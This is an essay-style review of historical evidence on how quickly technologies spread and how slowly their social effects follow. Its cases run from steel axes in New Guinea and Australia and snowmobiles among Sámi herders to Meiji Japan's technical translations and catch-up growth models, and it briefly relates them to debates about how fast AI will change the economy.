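Salisbury-Rowswell concluded that a society's standard of living rises in steps, which bears on the dispute over sudden and gradual change. In his view, people first use new goods to compete for power, then for pleasure, and only later see them as necessities and invest in keeping them. He had records for part of this. For ten months, in a district with no other supplier, he counted the goods that people took from him at fixed rates in return for food and work. Between the first three months of records and the next ten weeks, ceremonial valuables fell from 64% to 57%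 of what one clan took, while luxuries rose from 11% to 26%. These figures support his order of wants, but they can't show that living standards rise in steps, which would take decades of records.

### An axe and a predicted collapse

The most famous study of steel axes, *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952, reprinted in 1960) by the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, reports a much worse outcome. It describes the Yir Yoront, who lived on the western side of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. Sharp spent 29 months with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935.

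Only adult men made and owned stone axes. Women used them constantly, mainly to cut firewood, and had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative, so each loan confirmed the man's authority over the woman. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles to the south. Men got it through a chain of trading partners in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs.

Missions were a major source of steel axes and gave them to women and young men too. Some older men, who distrusted the missionaries and kept away, ended up borrowing axes from people who had always borrowed from them. These older men also needed their trading partners less. Sharp thought that people mostly spent the time steel saved sleeping, unlike what Salisbury-Rowswell found among the Siane.

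Sharp went further and predicted that the whole culture would collapse. The Yir Yoront had a totemic system in which myths tied each clan to particular places, animals and objects. The stone axe belonged to one clan's myths, but no myth explained where the steel axe and many other foreign goods came from. Sharp expected people to abandon their totemic beliefs and fall into anxiety, sorcery or apathy.

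*Goods and Gods* reports the fieldwork that John Taylor, an Australian doctoral student, did to find out what had happened. He made three field trips between 1968 and 1988 to Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that began as an Anglican mission in 1938. Children and adults could recite their main totems without hesitation, and Taylor could match their sacred sites to maps that Sharp had made in the 1930s. Men still owned the axes, so women had to borrow them.

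People had found several ways to fit the white newcomers into their beliefs. One clan told a myth about two brothers who set fire to a crowded hut, and had added an ending in which those who escaped unburnt became white people. In another story, God offered the ancestors guns, books and pencils, but the ancestors gave them back because writing was too hard. When no local story explained something, such as wild pigs, people assumed that white people had a story for it.

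Taylor thinks Sharp overstated how complete and rigid the system was. Sharp had listed over 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had owned as many, there would have been some 5,000 items, a catalogue of the entire world with no room for anything new. Taylor could not collect a list nearly that long from any clan, although he did not try the clan Sharp had used. He suggests that the distress Sharp saw was a short-lived worry about getting a regular supply of European goods.

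Taylor's follow-up isn't a perfect test. Only some of the Yir Yoront had moved to Edward River, and the rest lived at another mission about 65 km south. Much had also changed. The last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and people no longer performed rituals to increase their food supply because they bought most of their food at a store. By 1988 the settlement had serious problems with alcohol and violence. But these changes followed decades of missions, government control and settled living, and axes were a tiny part of that history. Taylor notes that Sharp used the axe to stand for Western goods in general.

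The mission's own records could easily have misled an outsider in the other direction, by suggesting that Christianity had replaced the old beliefs within a generation. They listed 417 celebrations of communion by 1962, and some 270 people had been baptized by 1967. But attendance at services had already fallen sharply by the time Taylor arrived in 1968, soon after the Queensland government took over the settlement from the Church.

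### Snowmobiles in Lapland

The reindeer sled disappeared from one district of northern Finland in about four years. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, reconstructed its replacement by the snowmobile among the Sámi herders of Utsjoki, Finland's northernmost parish, whom they call Lapps, as most outsiders then did. Their informants included herders who had lived through the change only a few years before. The sequence ran as follows:

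- **Late 1961:** Importers bring the first snowmobiles to northern Finland and exhibit them at markets.
- **Late 1962:** Four herders in Utsjoki buy machines.
- **1964:** Snowmobiles are in general use for herding.
- **1966–67:** The last man who still travels by reindeer sled, aged 70, decides to buy a snowmobile.
- **1968–69:** About 40 snowmobiles take part in the season's herding.

The four pioneers were young, wealthy and influential in the local herding association, and they persuaded others. Snowmobiles also suited the district's open hills. Herders who had them could gather reindeer so much faster that the others had to buy one, for $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, or give up herding. Fast adoption therefore does not show that everyone welcomed the change.

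Learning to herd with snowmobiles took roughly as long as acquiring them. The herders worked out over three or four years how eight to ten drivers could collect scattered reindeer and bring them to a corral. The engines frightened the animals at the entrance, so men on skis and on foot had to drive them in. The herders had stopped using dogs for this stage when the snowmobiles came, but later brought the dogs back. By 1968–69 they were holding six main roundups in a season instead of one or two.

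Pertti Pelto studied the Skolt Sámi village of Sevettijärvi in 1958–59, before snowmobiles arrived, so he had a measured starting point, which researchers rarely have. In *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), he compared it with what he found on later visits. According to Everett Rogers's summary in *Diffusion of Innovations*, almost all of the village's 72 households had a snowmobile by 1971. Over the same period, the average household's herd fell from 52 reindeer to 12, and about two-thirds of households gave up herding. Buying and running a machine took cash, which small herders could raise only by selling animals or finding other work. The reindeer also became wilder, because people spent less time among them.

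The decline in herding continued long after everyone had a snowmobile. Panu Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, reports that all of Sevettijärvi's Skolt Sámi lived partly from reindeer in 1951, but only 25% were involved in herding in 2002. He attributes the decline to government policy as well as machines. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began subsidizing herders, but only those with at least 80 reindeer. In 2002, 18 of the village's 41 herding households had fewer than that. The snowmobile probably explains much of what Pelto saw in the 1960s, but it doesn't explain all of the later losses.

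The snowmobile had different effects elsewhere. Müller-Wille and Pelto found that Inuit in the Canadian Arctic expanded their hunting and trapping after they got snowmobiles. Many people saw the loss of dog teams there as one more defeat for Inuit culture, a view Pavri discusses in *Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic*. Stammler argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra* that the snowmobile was never as revolutionary among the nomadic herders of northern Russia as it was in Finland. State organizations own most of the reindeer on Russia's Kola Peninsula, so herders there did not face the same choice as a small owner in Sevettijärvi. Herders still have good reason to keep their sleds in parts of the Russian north where fuel and spare parts don't arrive reliably.

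### A script built from an idea

Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, knew that white people could put speech on paper. From about 1809 he tried to do the same for Cherokee. He began with a separate sign for each word, but soon had too many to remember. He then noticed that Cherokee words are built from a limited number of syllables, and by about 1821 he had a syllabary of 86 signs, one of which later dropped out. He took some shapes from English print but not their sounds, so the sign that looks like a W stands for "la".

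In 1940 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used the term "stimulus diffusion" for cases in which the idea of a technology crosses from one society to another, but somebody in the second society has to invent a working version. Sequoyah took about 12 years to invent a writing system for Cherokee in this way. That is much longer than it takes to accept a steel axe, but he had the great advantage of knowing that writing was possible, and he took far less time than the many centuries over which other peoples had developed it from scratch.

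The Cherokee syllabary spread fast. A fluent speaker already knew every sound in it and only had to learn the signs, which missionaries in the 1820s said could take a few days. Learners didn't need school or English. Cherokees used it for letters to relatives who had moved west, and healers wrote down their formulas in it. In 1828 the Cherokee Nation launched a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, in both languages.

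In the federal census of 1835, about 43% of Cherokee households had at least one person who could read Cherokee, compared with about 18% for English. This is less than some enthusiastic accounts suggest, which claim that nearly the whole nation could read within a few years. It is still remarkable, because the syllabary had been finished only 14 years earlier, while mission schools had been teaching English for over 30 years. These figures are for households, so a family of six with a single reader counts as a reading household.

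### Horses before the horsemen

Nobody recorded when horses first reached most of the Great Plains, so historians inferred the dates from colonial documents. In the usual account, the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico drove out the Spaniards in 1680 and acquired their herds, and horses then spread northwards through trade and raiding. By the middle of the 18th century, European travellers described mounted peoples far to the north. On this account, societies on the northern Plains took up the horse and reorganized their lives around it within about two generations.

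In 2023 the archaeologist William Taylor and a large team of colleagues published a study of horse remains in *Science*, under the title *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies*. Native scholars took part, and some of their nations' traditions had long put the horse's arrival before the Pueblo Revolt. The team used four kinds of evidence:

- **Radiocarbon** gave the approximate date at which each horse died.
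- **DNA** showed that the early horses were mainly of Spanish descent, with British ancestry coming in later.
- **Isotopes**, variants of chemical elements that an animal takes in with food and water, helped to show where it had grown up and what it ate.
- **Damage and wear on bones and teeth** indicated whether people had ridden it or cared for it.

"Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies" concludes that horses had reached the northern Rockies and the central Plains by the first half of the 17th century, probably through Native trade networks, and that Native people were already breeding them, riding them and including them in ceremonies.

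The earlier dates mean that horses spread quickly, reaching some 1,000 km or more beyond the Spanish colony in New Mexico within about 50 years of its founding in 1598, with almost no Europeans present. They also mean that the mounted societies travellers described in the 18th century had had a century or so to develop, instead of a few decades, so the social change looks much more gradual.

The sample of bones is small, and radiocarbon dates from this period can be off by decades. One early horse in Wyoming, like the Goroka woman's axe blade, is much better evidence that people had adopted a new technology than of how much they used it.

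### How quickly tools and their effects spread

| Case | First arrival | Extent of use later | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel axes, Siane | After 1933 | All adult men by 1953 at the latest | Memories and observation |
| Steel axes, Yir Yoront | By trade, then from missions after 1915 | Common by the mid-1930s | Sharp's fieldwork |
| Snowmobiles, Utsjoki | 1962 | Universal among herders by about 1967 | Interviews soon afterwards |
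| Cherokee syllabary | About 1821 | About 43% of households by 1835 | Census |
| Horses, northern Rockies | By about 1650 | Widespread by the 18th century | Dated bones and travellers' accounts |

In the best-documented cases, people took up the new technology within 5 to 20 years. They adopted it fastest where it did a job that everyone was already doing. Siane men knew how to clear a garden, and Sámi herders knew where their reindeer went in winter. They had to learn a new technique, but they already had a reason to do the work. National adoption lags are often much longer, partly because they include the years before a technology reaches the country.

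The social effects took longer and were harder to predict. Bride-prices among the Siane were still adjusting 20 years after the first steel arrived, and the concentration of reindeer ownership in Sevettijärvi continued for at least 40 years. Sharp, who knew the Yir Yoront well, was wrong about the collapse of their beliefs. One reason the social effects took longer is that a man can start using an axe on his own, but he can't change marriage payments or herding rights unless other people change too. These effects also had more time to mix with those of missions, subsidies and war, so it is much easier to date the arrival of an axe than to identify its social effects.

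The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of societies, some of which researchers chose because the change had been dramatic. New tools don't always catch on so fast, as the man who preferred shells to an axe and the herders of the Russian tundra show, but nobody has counted such cases. The fieldworkers were also outsiders who often relied on a few informants. Margaret Mead's study of Manus, an island off New Guinea where people set out to change their whole way of life at once, has similar problems on a larger scale.

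A society can adopt a tool quickly without being able to make it. The Siane could use steel axes within a few years but couldn't make them, and the herders of Utsjoki depended on factories for engines and on shops for fuel. Plains peoples could at least breed their own horses. Among these cases, only the Cherokees created their own version of the technology, which was writing, and they needed just the idea, a pen and some paper. A quick switch from stone to steel is therefore weak evidence that a rival could quickly match an AI breakthrough, though it is better evidence that customers would quickly adopt the finished product if someone were willing to supply it.

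## Societies said to have changed within a lifetime

An axe or a snowmobile changes a few kinds of work, but some writers claim that whole societies have exchanged one way of life for another within a single lifetime. Two of the best-known examples are Manus, an island north of New Guinea, from 1928 to 1953, and Japan from the arrival of American warships in 1853 to its victory over Russia in 1905. Economists have studied how many years a wider range of countries took to double their incomes once growth had begun.

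### Margaret Mead's return to Manus

In 1928 Margaret Mead and her husband, Reo Fortune, studied Pere, a village of the Titan people on the south coast of Manus. Its houses stood on posts over a lagoon, and people moved between them by canoe. Families linked by marriage competed for prestige by exchanging food, dogs' teeth and shell beads. When someone fell seriously ill, relatives consulted the ghosts of the dead to find out whose misconduct had caused the illness.

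Mead came back in June 1953 with two assistants, Theodore Schwartz and Lenora Shargo. Schwartz and Smith (2021) recount in *Like Fire* that the first man to greet them wore white trousers, a dress shirt, a necktie and leather shoes. The village now stood on land, in straight rows like a military base. Its people had publicly given up many of their old customs and attended a church of their own. They settled everything from fishing trips to child care by a show of hands. They called these changes the New Way.

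In *New Lives for Old* (1956), Mead argued that changing everything at once can be easier than changing a little at a time. She thought the parts of a culture support one another, so a new practice set among old ones causes friction. She therefore thought people who take up a new technology or kind of economy would do better to change their houses, clothes and food as well. Her evidence was the contrast between her two visits, including how people she had known as children lived as adults.

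The use of young men's wages supports part of this argument. Paliau Maloat, who later led the New Way, told Schwartz that his first job, cooking for a Chinese trader, paid £5 for two years' work. He spent half of it in a store. When he got home, a kinsman opened his box and divided the contents and the remaining money among the family. Paliau still had to pay the colonial tax, so he went away to work again. Elders all over Manus used young men's earnings for marriage exchanges in this way. A man who refused on his own would have lost his chance of a wife and of any standing in the village. The village would have had no reason to punish anyone if everyone had given up the exchanges together.

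Schwartz also met the leaders of seven other reform attempts. Most attacked particular customs, above all the marriage exchanges, and only within their own village or a few related ones. None kept a broad following. Paliau asked for much more and brought together dozens of villages. Schwartz and Smith think the other reformers' modest aims help to explain their limited success, which would support Mead, but they also credit Paliau's talent for organizing, which the others lacked. With one success and seven failures under different leaders, we can't tell how much the size of the programme mattered.

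The story of the wages shows why people may need to change together, but not that they need to change everything. For example, a village could have ended its marriage exchanges and continued living over the lagoon.

### Forty years of preparation

A guide to Schwartz's archive, UC San Diego Library's *Theodore Schwartz Papers, 1935-1993*, describes Manus as thrust out of isolation during the Second World War. The islanders had in fact been dealing with Europeans for decades:

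| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1911 | Germany opens a government post at Lorengau, while German companies recruit New Guineans for plantations |
| 1913 | Catholic missionaries establish their first station in the islands |
| 1914 | Australia takes over German New Guinea |
| About 1930 | The Titan of the south coast become Christians |
| About 1937 | Napo, a policeman home on leave, calls on the young men of his village to end the marriage exchanges |
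| 1942 | Japanese forces occupy the islands |
| 1944 | American forces drive them out and build a huge base |
| 1946 | Paliau launches his movement |

Mead saw Pere in 1928 and not again until 1953, so her two visits can't show when in those 25 years the changes happened. The conversion to Christianity came within a couple of years of her first visit. Napo's campaign shows that some people already wanted to end the central institution of village life before any American soldier arrived.

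The war still made an enormous difference. The American base covered about 64 square kilometres and had housing for 150,000 troops, and more than a million passed through. The Kirkus review of *New Lives for Old* says that, in Mead's account, the Americans impressed the islanders with their generosity and concern for individuals. Schwartz and Smith add that the islanders especially noticed the Black soldiers, whose construction units built roads and a bridge. Few islanders seem to have realized that the army segregated these soldiers and gave them most of the manual labour. They mistook a wartime army, in which military discipline made people cooperate, for the American way of life.

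The best technology available to the islanders improved sharply in 1944 and then declined. By late 1947 jungle was growing back over the base. People kept army clothes and other surplus, but they could not make such things and had little money to buy them. The New Way spread quickly as a system for organizing villages, so Manus is a better example of a society changing quickly than of one adopting technology quickly.

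Even the social change was less complete than it looked. In 1947 some of Paliau's followers threw away their possessions, expecting the dead to return with unlimited manufactured goods. Anthropologists call such a movement a cargo cult, and this one was supposed to be over by 1953. Mead went home that December after a six-month restudy (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). A few months later, Schwartz and Shargo found that many people in the neighbouring village of Bunai, whom they thought they knew well, were secretly consulting ghosts almost every night in the hope of bringing back the dead with the goods.

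Schwartz's evidence on these events is unusually good. According to *The Paliau Movement*, an article in CDAMM's reference work on such movements, he collected detailed accounts of the movement's founding and early years. He published them in *The Paliau movement in the Admiralty Islands, 1946-1954* (1962) and kept returning until 1995. In 1973 Paliau surprised him by dancing in full traditional dress. Twenty years earlier, Schwartz had seen few signs of traditional dancing in the New Way's villages.

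### The trouble with "Stone Age" people

The cover of the 2001 edition of *New Lives for Old* describes the islanders of 1928 as living with a Stone Age technology, and Kirkus Reviews puts their culture "thousands of years behind the times". The anthropologist Johannes Fabian criticized this way of writing in *Time and the Other* (1983). Fieldworkers have to share time with the people they study, because they learn by talking, waiting and living alongside them. Yet when they get home, Fabian argues, they write about those people as if they belonged to an earlier age. He calls this the "denial of coevalness", a refusal to treat the people they studied as contemporaries.

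This habit distorts estimates of how fast a society changed. If a writer places the Titan thousands of years in the past, the 25 years up to 1953 appear to contain thousands of years of progress. This sets the time taken to copy something against the time taken to invent it, as Diamond's comparison for the New Guinea Highlands does.

The label also leaves out earlier contact. Well before 1928, Titan raiders had captured firearms from trading vessels, and men from the islands had gone to work for Europeans to get steel tools, cloth and tobacco. By the time of the war, people were displaying heavy strings of colonial shillings at marriage exchanges. They paid taxes in a 20th-century empire and worked as labourers for its lowest wages.

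"Stone Age" can be shorthand for the tools people have, without suggesting where they stand in history. In that sense it accurately describes some societies, such as the Siane before 1933, but it describes Manus in 1928 poorly.

### Japan from Perry to Tsushima

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had allowed very little contact with Europeans for more than two centuries. In May 1905, when a child who saw Perry's ships at age ten would have been 62, the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet near the island of Tsushima.

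Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) gives the usual account, that Japan transformed itself "almost overnight from a peasant economy to an industrial powerhouse". Japan's victory over Russia at Tsushima is weaker evidence for this than it seems. British shipyards had built all six of the battleships Japan had when the war began, and Japan started building its first battleship at home only in 1905. Japan also borrowed heavily in London and New York to pay for the war. Russia was also still catching up with the leading industrial powers, and was fighting thousands of kilometres from its main cities at the end of a single railway line. The victory shows that within about 50 years Japan could buy, crew and command the most advanced warships in the world, but it took longer to be able to build them.

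Japan had also done much of the groundwork before Perry came:

- **Schooling:** The sociologist Ronald Dore estimated that by 1868 about 40% of boys and 10% of girls received some schooling outside the home.
- **Commerce:** Edo had about a million inhabitants in the 18th century, and merchants in Osaka were trading rice futures by 1730.
- **Dutch learning:** Scholars studied European medicine, astronomy and gunnery from Dutch books that came in through a trading post at Nagasaki. In 1850, three years before Perry, engineers in the domain of Saga used one of these books to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

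Historians disagree about how far this groundwork had raised incomes. By one estimate, output per head grew by 0.26% a year between 1721 and 1874, which is very slow but adds up to almost 50%. Others doubt that there is direct evidence for this growth.

### A library of barbarian books

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein think the groundwork lacked the most important part, technical knowledge in a language Japanese people could read. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), they search library catalogues to count the technical books available in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

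Japanese readers were little better off, and translation was hard because Japanese had no words for things like the railway or the telegraph. Soon after Perry's arrival, the shogun's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce dictionaries. The translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". They also had to agree on one word for each thing. The institute printed only 200 copies of its first English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, but a large reprint followed in 1866 and a much bigger technical dictionary appeared in 1871.

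Perry brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to Japan in 1854, yet for the rest of that decade writers kept coining about 100 new Japanese words a year. The number rose to about 500 after the first dictionary and to more than 1,000 after the dictionary of 1871. Translators produced eight Western technical books in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, and had produced 608 by 1900. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators they could identify were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that others could paraphrase and sell.

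Ishikawa Masatatsu, who opened Japan's first cotton mill in 1867, had no such books. He advised the lord of a southern domain, who had an English book on cotton spinning. Ishikawa knew Dutch but no English, so he had to wait a year for a Dutch translation. The mill opened 11 years after his appointment.

This story also shows that Dutch learning was more useful than the book counts suggest. Juhász and colleagues found only 23 Dutch titles among the 463 pre-1870 foreign technical books in Japanese libraries. But their count excludes medicine and pure science, which were among the main subjects of Dutch learning, and it can't measure the value of having people who could read a European language at all.

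### Did the books cause the growth?

To test whether translation helped industry, Juhász and colleagues first estimated which industries could gain the most from it. They compared the wording of 460 English technical manuals from the mid-19th century with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They used cosine similarity, which compares word frequencies and is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Manuals on charcoal scored low, while manuals on textiles scored high because they, like the patents, often mentioned spinning machines and steam engines.

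They compared these scores with the growth of each industry's exports from 1880 to 1910, in Japan and 36 other countries and regions. In Japan, if one industry scored one standard deviation higher than another, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, enough to roughly triple relative to the other's in ten years. Its productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The effect was similar but smaller in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian. There was no effect on average in regions without technical books in their own language, and in Asia and other poor regions exports tended to shift away from the industries that relied most on British technology. Japan also followed this pattern until 1890.

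This is stronger evidence than the usual comparison of Japan before and after 1868, because it accounts for causes that affected all industries alike. For example, silver lost about half its value against gold between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Japan's currency was based on silver, so its exports became cheaper abroad. But the fall in silver would have helped charcoal as well as cotton, and China, which also used silver, had no comparable surge.

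The harder problem is that Japan also learned British technology directly from people. The Japanese government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and sent students abroad. The founders of the Osaka mill, which began spinning in 1883 and became a model for others, had a Japanese student train in a Lancashire factory. Industries that could gain most from books could also gain most from foreign engineers, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. Juhász and colleagues claim only that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary, and they don't think it was sufficient.

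How sudden Japan's transformation was depends on the measure:

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later change | Equivalent at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical books in Japanese | Grew 1.6% a year, 1600–1860 | Grew 8.8% a year, 1870–1900 | 30 years of growth equal about 160 |
| Output per head | Grew 0.6% a year, 1870–85 | Grew 1.4% a year, 1885–1900 | 15 years of growth equal about 35 |
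| Manufactures as a share of exports | Flat at around 25%, 1868–83 | Rose to about 60% by 1896 | No upward trend to compare |

The change in Japan's exports best fits the word "overnight", but it began 30 years after Perry arrived and 15 years after the Meiji Restoration, when reformers overthrew the shogun. Exports were also a small part of the economy. In 1900, Japan's output per head was still growing by 1.4% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 50 years.

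The translators worked from British manuals that were often decades old, so the steep rise in Japanese technical books is evidence about how fast a society can absorb knowledge that others have already written down.

### The same pressure on China

Qing China faced European gunboats before Japan did. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and forced it to open several ports. Japanese reformers took this as a warning. Chinese officials also tried to acquire Western technology. In 1865 they founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai, which made guns and ships and soon had a translation department. In 1870 there were more technical books in Chinese than in Japanese, according to counts by Juhász and colleagues. Yet Japan defeated China easily in the war of 1894–95.

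One difference between Japan and China was government revenue. Japan's new government reformed its land tax in 1873, and by 1884 it was collecting about eight times as much tax per person as China. In 1880 Japan spent 11% of its budget on education. With an eighth of the revenue per person, China would have had to spend about 88% of its budget to match that amount per person. By 1890, 91% of Japanese boys and 72% of girls were enrolled in elementary school, so many more people could soon read a translated manual.

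China also suffered the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed tens of millions of people and devastated some of its richest provinces. After the war of 1894–95, Japan imposed an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, more than twice China's tax revenue in 1884. China was also roughly ten times as populous as Japan. The two countries differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive, but it does show that a country that encounters superior technology may not adopt it quickly, even when its officials want to.

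The gap between Japan and China was smaller inside the factories. In 1910 Japanese mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as British mills in spinning and 98% in weaving, while Chinese mills produced 79% and 66%. Chinese workers and managers had therefore learned to run imported machines fairly well, but spreading modern industry through a whole economy was harder.

### Why latecomers can grow faster

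In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron explained fast industrialization in poor countries by what he called the advantages of backwardness. A latecomer, he argued, can borrow a large stock of technology without having to invent it. The further behind a country is when it begins to industrialize, the more it can borrow, and the more likely it is to start with a sudden spurt in manufacturing. It also lacks things that Britain had built up slowly, such as private capital and experienced entrepreneurs, so it needs substitutes. In Germany the substitute was large investment banks, and in Russia it was the state. Juhász and colleagues see the Japanese government's translation programme as another substitute.

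Two other economists, Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, put numbers on the advantage of starting late. They measured how long each country took to go from 10% to 20% of the income per head that the United States had in 1985, or from roughly $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 prices. Among countries that reached the lower level before 1950, the median was 45 years. Among those that reached it later, it was 15. Angus Maddison's estimates of past incomes give approximate figures for three countries:

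| Country | Reached $2,000 | Reached $4,000 | Years | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 1840 | About 1890 | 50 | 1.4% a year |
| Japan | Late 1920s | About 1960 | 30 | 2.3% a year |
| South Korea | About 1970 | About 1980 | 10 | 7.2% a year |

Japan's average growth rate covers a period that includes a war, which left its people poorer in 1950 than in 1929, so its peacetime growth was faster than the average.

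### A simple model of catching up

Robert Lucas built this idea into a small model in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000). All countries start out equally poor. One of them begins to grow in 1800, at 2% a year, and never speeds up. The others join at different dates, and each then grows at approximately this rate:

growth rate = α + β × ln(leader's income ÷ follower's income)

Here α is the leader's growth rate, 0.02, and β, which Lucas set at 0.025, measures how strongly a follower benefits from being behind. The natural logarithm, ln, is zero when the two incomes are equal, so a country that has caught up grows at the leader's 2%. The logarithm of the gap shrinks by 2.5% a year, which means that it halves about every 28 years. Working through the formula for different starting dates gives:

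| Country starts growing in | Leader's income relative to its own | First-year growth rate | Years to double its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (the leader) | 1 | 2% | 35 |
| 1850 | 2.7 times | 4.5% | 17 |
| 1900 | 7.4 times | 7% | 11 |
| 1950 | 20 times | 9.5% | 8 |
| 2000 | 55 times | 12% | 6 |

The model reproduces the pattern that Parente and Prescott found, but it makes catching up look too easy. It predicts that a country that began to grow in 1885 would start at a little over 6% a year, but Japan grew at only 1.4% a year over the next 15 years. South Korea's growth after 1970 is much closer to the model's prediction, perhaps because better schools, cheaper transport and more foreign companies to learn from had made copying easier.

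In Lucas's model, the frontier moves at a steady 2% a year, so a follower's fast growth is not evidence that the frontier has jumped. The follower's growth also slows as it runs out of things to copy. Japan's output per head grew by about 9% a year in the 1960s, when it was still well behind the United States, and by about 1% a year in the 1990s.

Fast catch-up shows how quickly people can put known technology to work. South Korea built factories, power stations and schools quickly enough to double its income in a decade, so the time that construction and training take does not by itself hold an economy to 2% growth a year. But the South Koreans knew in advance that the steel mills and shipyards they were building would work, while inventors usually don't know whether their inventions will.

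### Followers that never caught up

The countries in Parente and Prescott's comparison had all reached the lower income level by 1965, so the 15-year median leaves out countries that never did. William Baumol's 1986 study had a similar selection problem. He found that among 16 industrial countries, those that were poorer in 1870 had grown faster over the next century. Bradford DeLong pointed out that Baumol's list consisted of countries that had become rich. When DeLong instead used countries that had looked promising in 1870, which added Argentina, Chile and Portugal, among others, the tendency to catch up largely disappeared.

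Gerschenkron's examples have the same limitation, since Germany and Russia did industrialize. Having more technology to borrow didn't help most countries that were further behind. Juhász and colleagues count only four kinds of high-income country today: English-speaking countries, countries close to England, countries rich in natural resources, and Japan with its former colonies. Many poor countries built railways and opened banks in the 19th century, as Japan did, but grew much more slowly.

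In Lucas's model, income in a country that hasn't started growing stays flat while the leader's grows 2% a year. The model doesn't explain why the country hasn't started. For a long time, falling behind in this way was more common than catching up. Lant Pritchett estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that the ratio of income per head between the richest and the poorest countries grew about fivefold from 1870 to 1990.

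## Data on how fast technologies spread, from steam to AI

Income figures show that many poor countries fell further behind after 1870, but not whether new technology reached them late or arrived promptly and was little used. Economists can distinguish the two using yearly records of how many telephones, tractors or tonnes of steel each country had. Their findings are now part of a dispute about how quickly AI will change the economy.

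### Late arrival and light use

The oldest approach is to count adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches measured the share of corn land in several US states that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. The share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling, which gives a curve shaped like a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the usual formula:

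share of adopters = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the time in years, c is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption and a fixes the starting date. Suppose c is 100% and b is 0.4. The share takes six years to go from 1% to 10%, and another five and a half to reach 50%. At 1% it gains 0.4 percentage points a year, and at 50% it gains 10. The rise can therefore look sudden even though the curve is continuous.

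A count of adopters leaves out how much each one uses the technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that an S-curve no longer fits the data once they include intensity of use. They also found that countries typically differ about five times as much in their use of a technology as in income per head.

A hypothetical example shows why adoption lag and intensity of use need separate measures. The telephone is invented in 1900. Countries A and B start using it in 1940, a lag of 40 years, and country C starts in 1960, a lag of 60 years. A and C will eventually have 60 telephones per 100 people, and B will have 15. Each country reaches 20% of its eventual level after 10 years of use, 60% after 30, 70% after 40 and 90% after 60.

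| Telephones per 100 people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 1970 | 36 | 9 | 12 |
| 2000 | 54 | 13.5 | 42 |

Societies A and B have the same adoption lag, but B has about as many telephones in 2000 as A had in 1951. Society C started 20 years after B, yet has three times as many telephones as B in 2000. B and C look similar in 1970, and figures from a single year can't show that C started late while B uses telephones lightly.

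### Estimating when a technology arrived

Few countries recorded the first use of anything, so economists estimate the date from the shape of later growth. With some details left out, the equation is:

log of use = intensity + trend × t + k × ln(t − invention year − adoption lag)

The brackets contain the number of years since adoption. The logarithm of that number rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the 50th and the 51st. A country whose use is still rising steeply, after allowing for its income, probably adopted the technology recently. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down.

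Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least 25% of the differences in income per head between countries.

A draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the average at 47 years. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster than one invented ten years earlier. Adoption sped up at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. The four "East Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan) often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. They adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as rich countries,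 which fits their rapid catch-up growth.

An estimated adoption date can differ from the date of first use. For steam and motor ships, the draft gives 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. But Japanese companies were already running steamships in the 1870s. The equation explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's figures, because it can't account for the destruction of the merchant fleet in the Second World War. Comin and Hobijn also dropped about a third of their 1,278 estimates as implausible or imprecise, so the averages are more reliable than the date for any one country.

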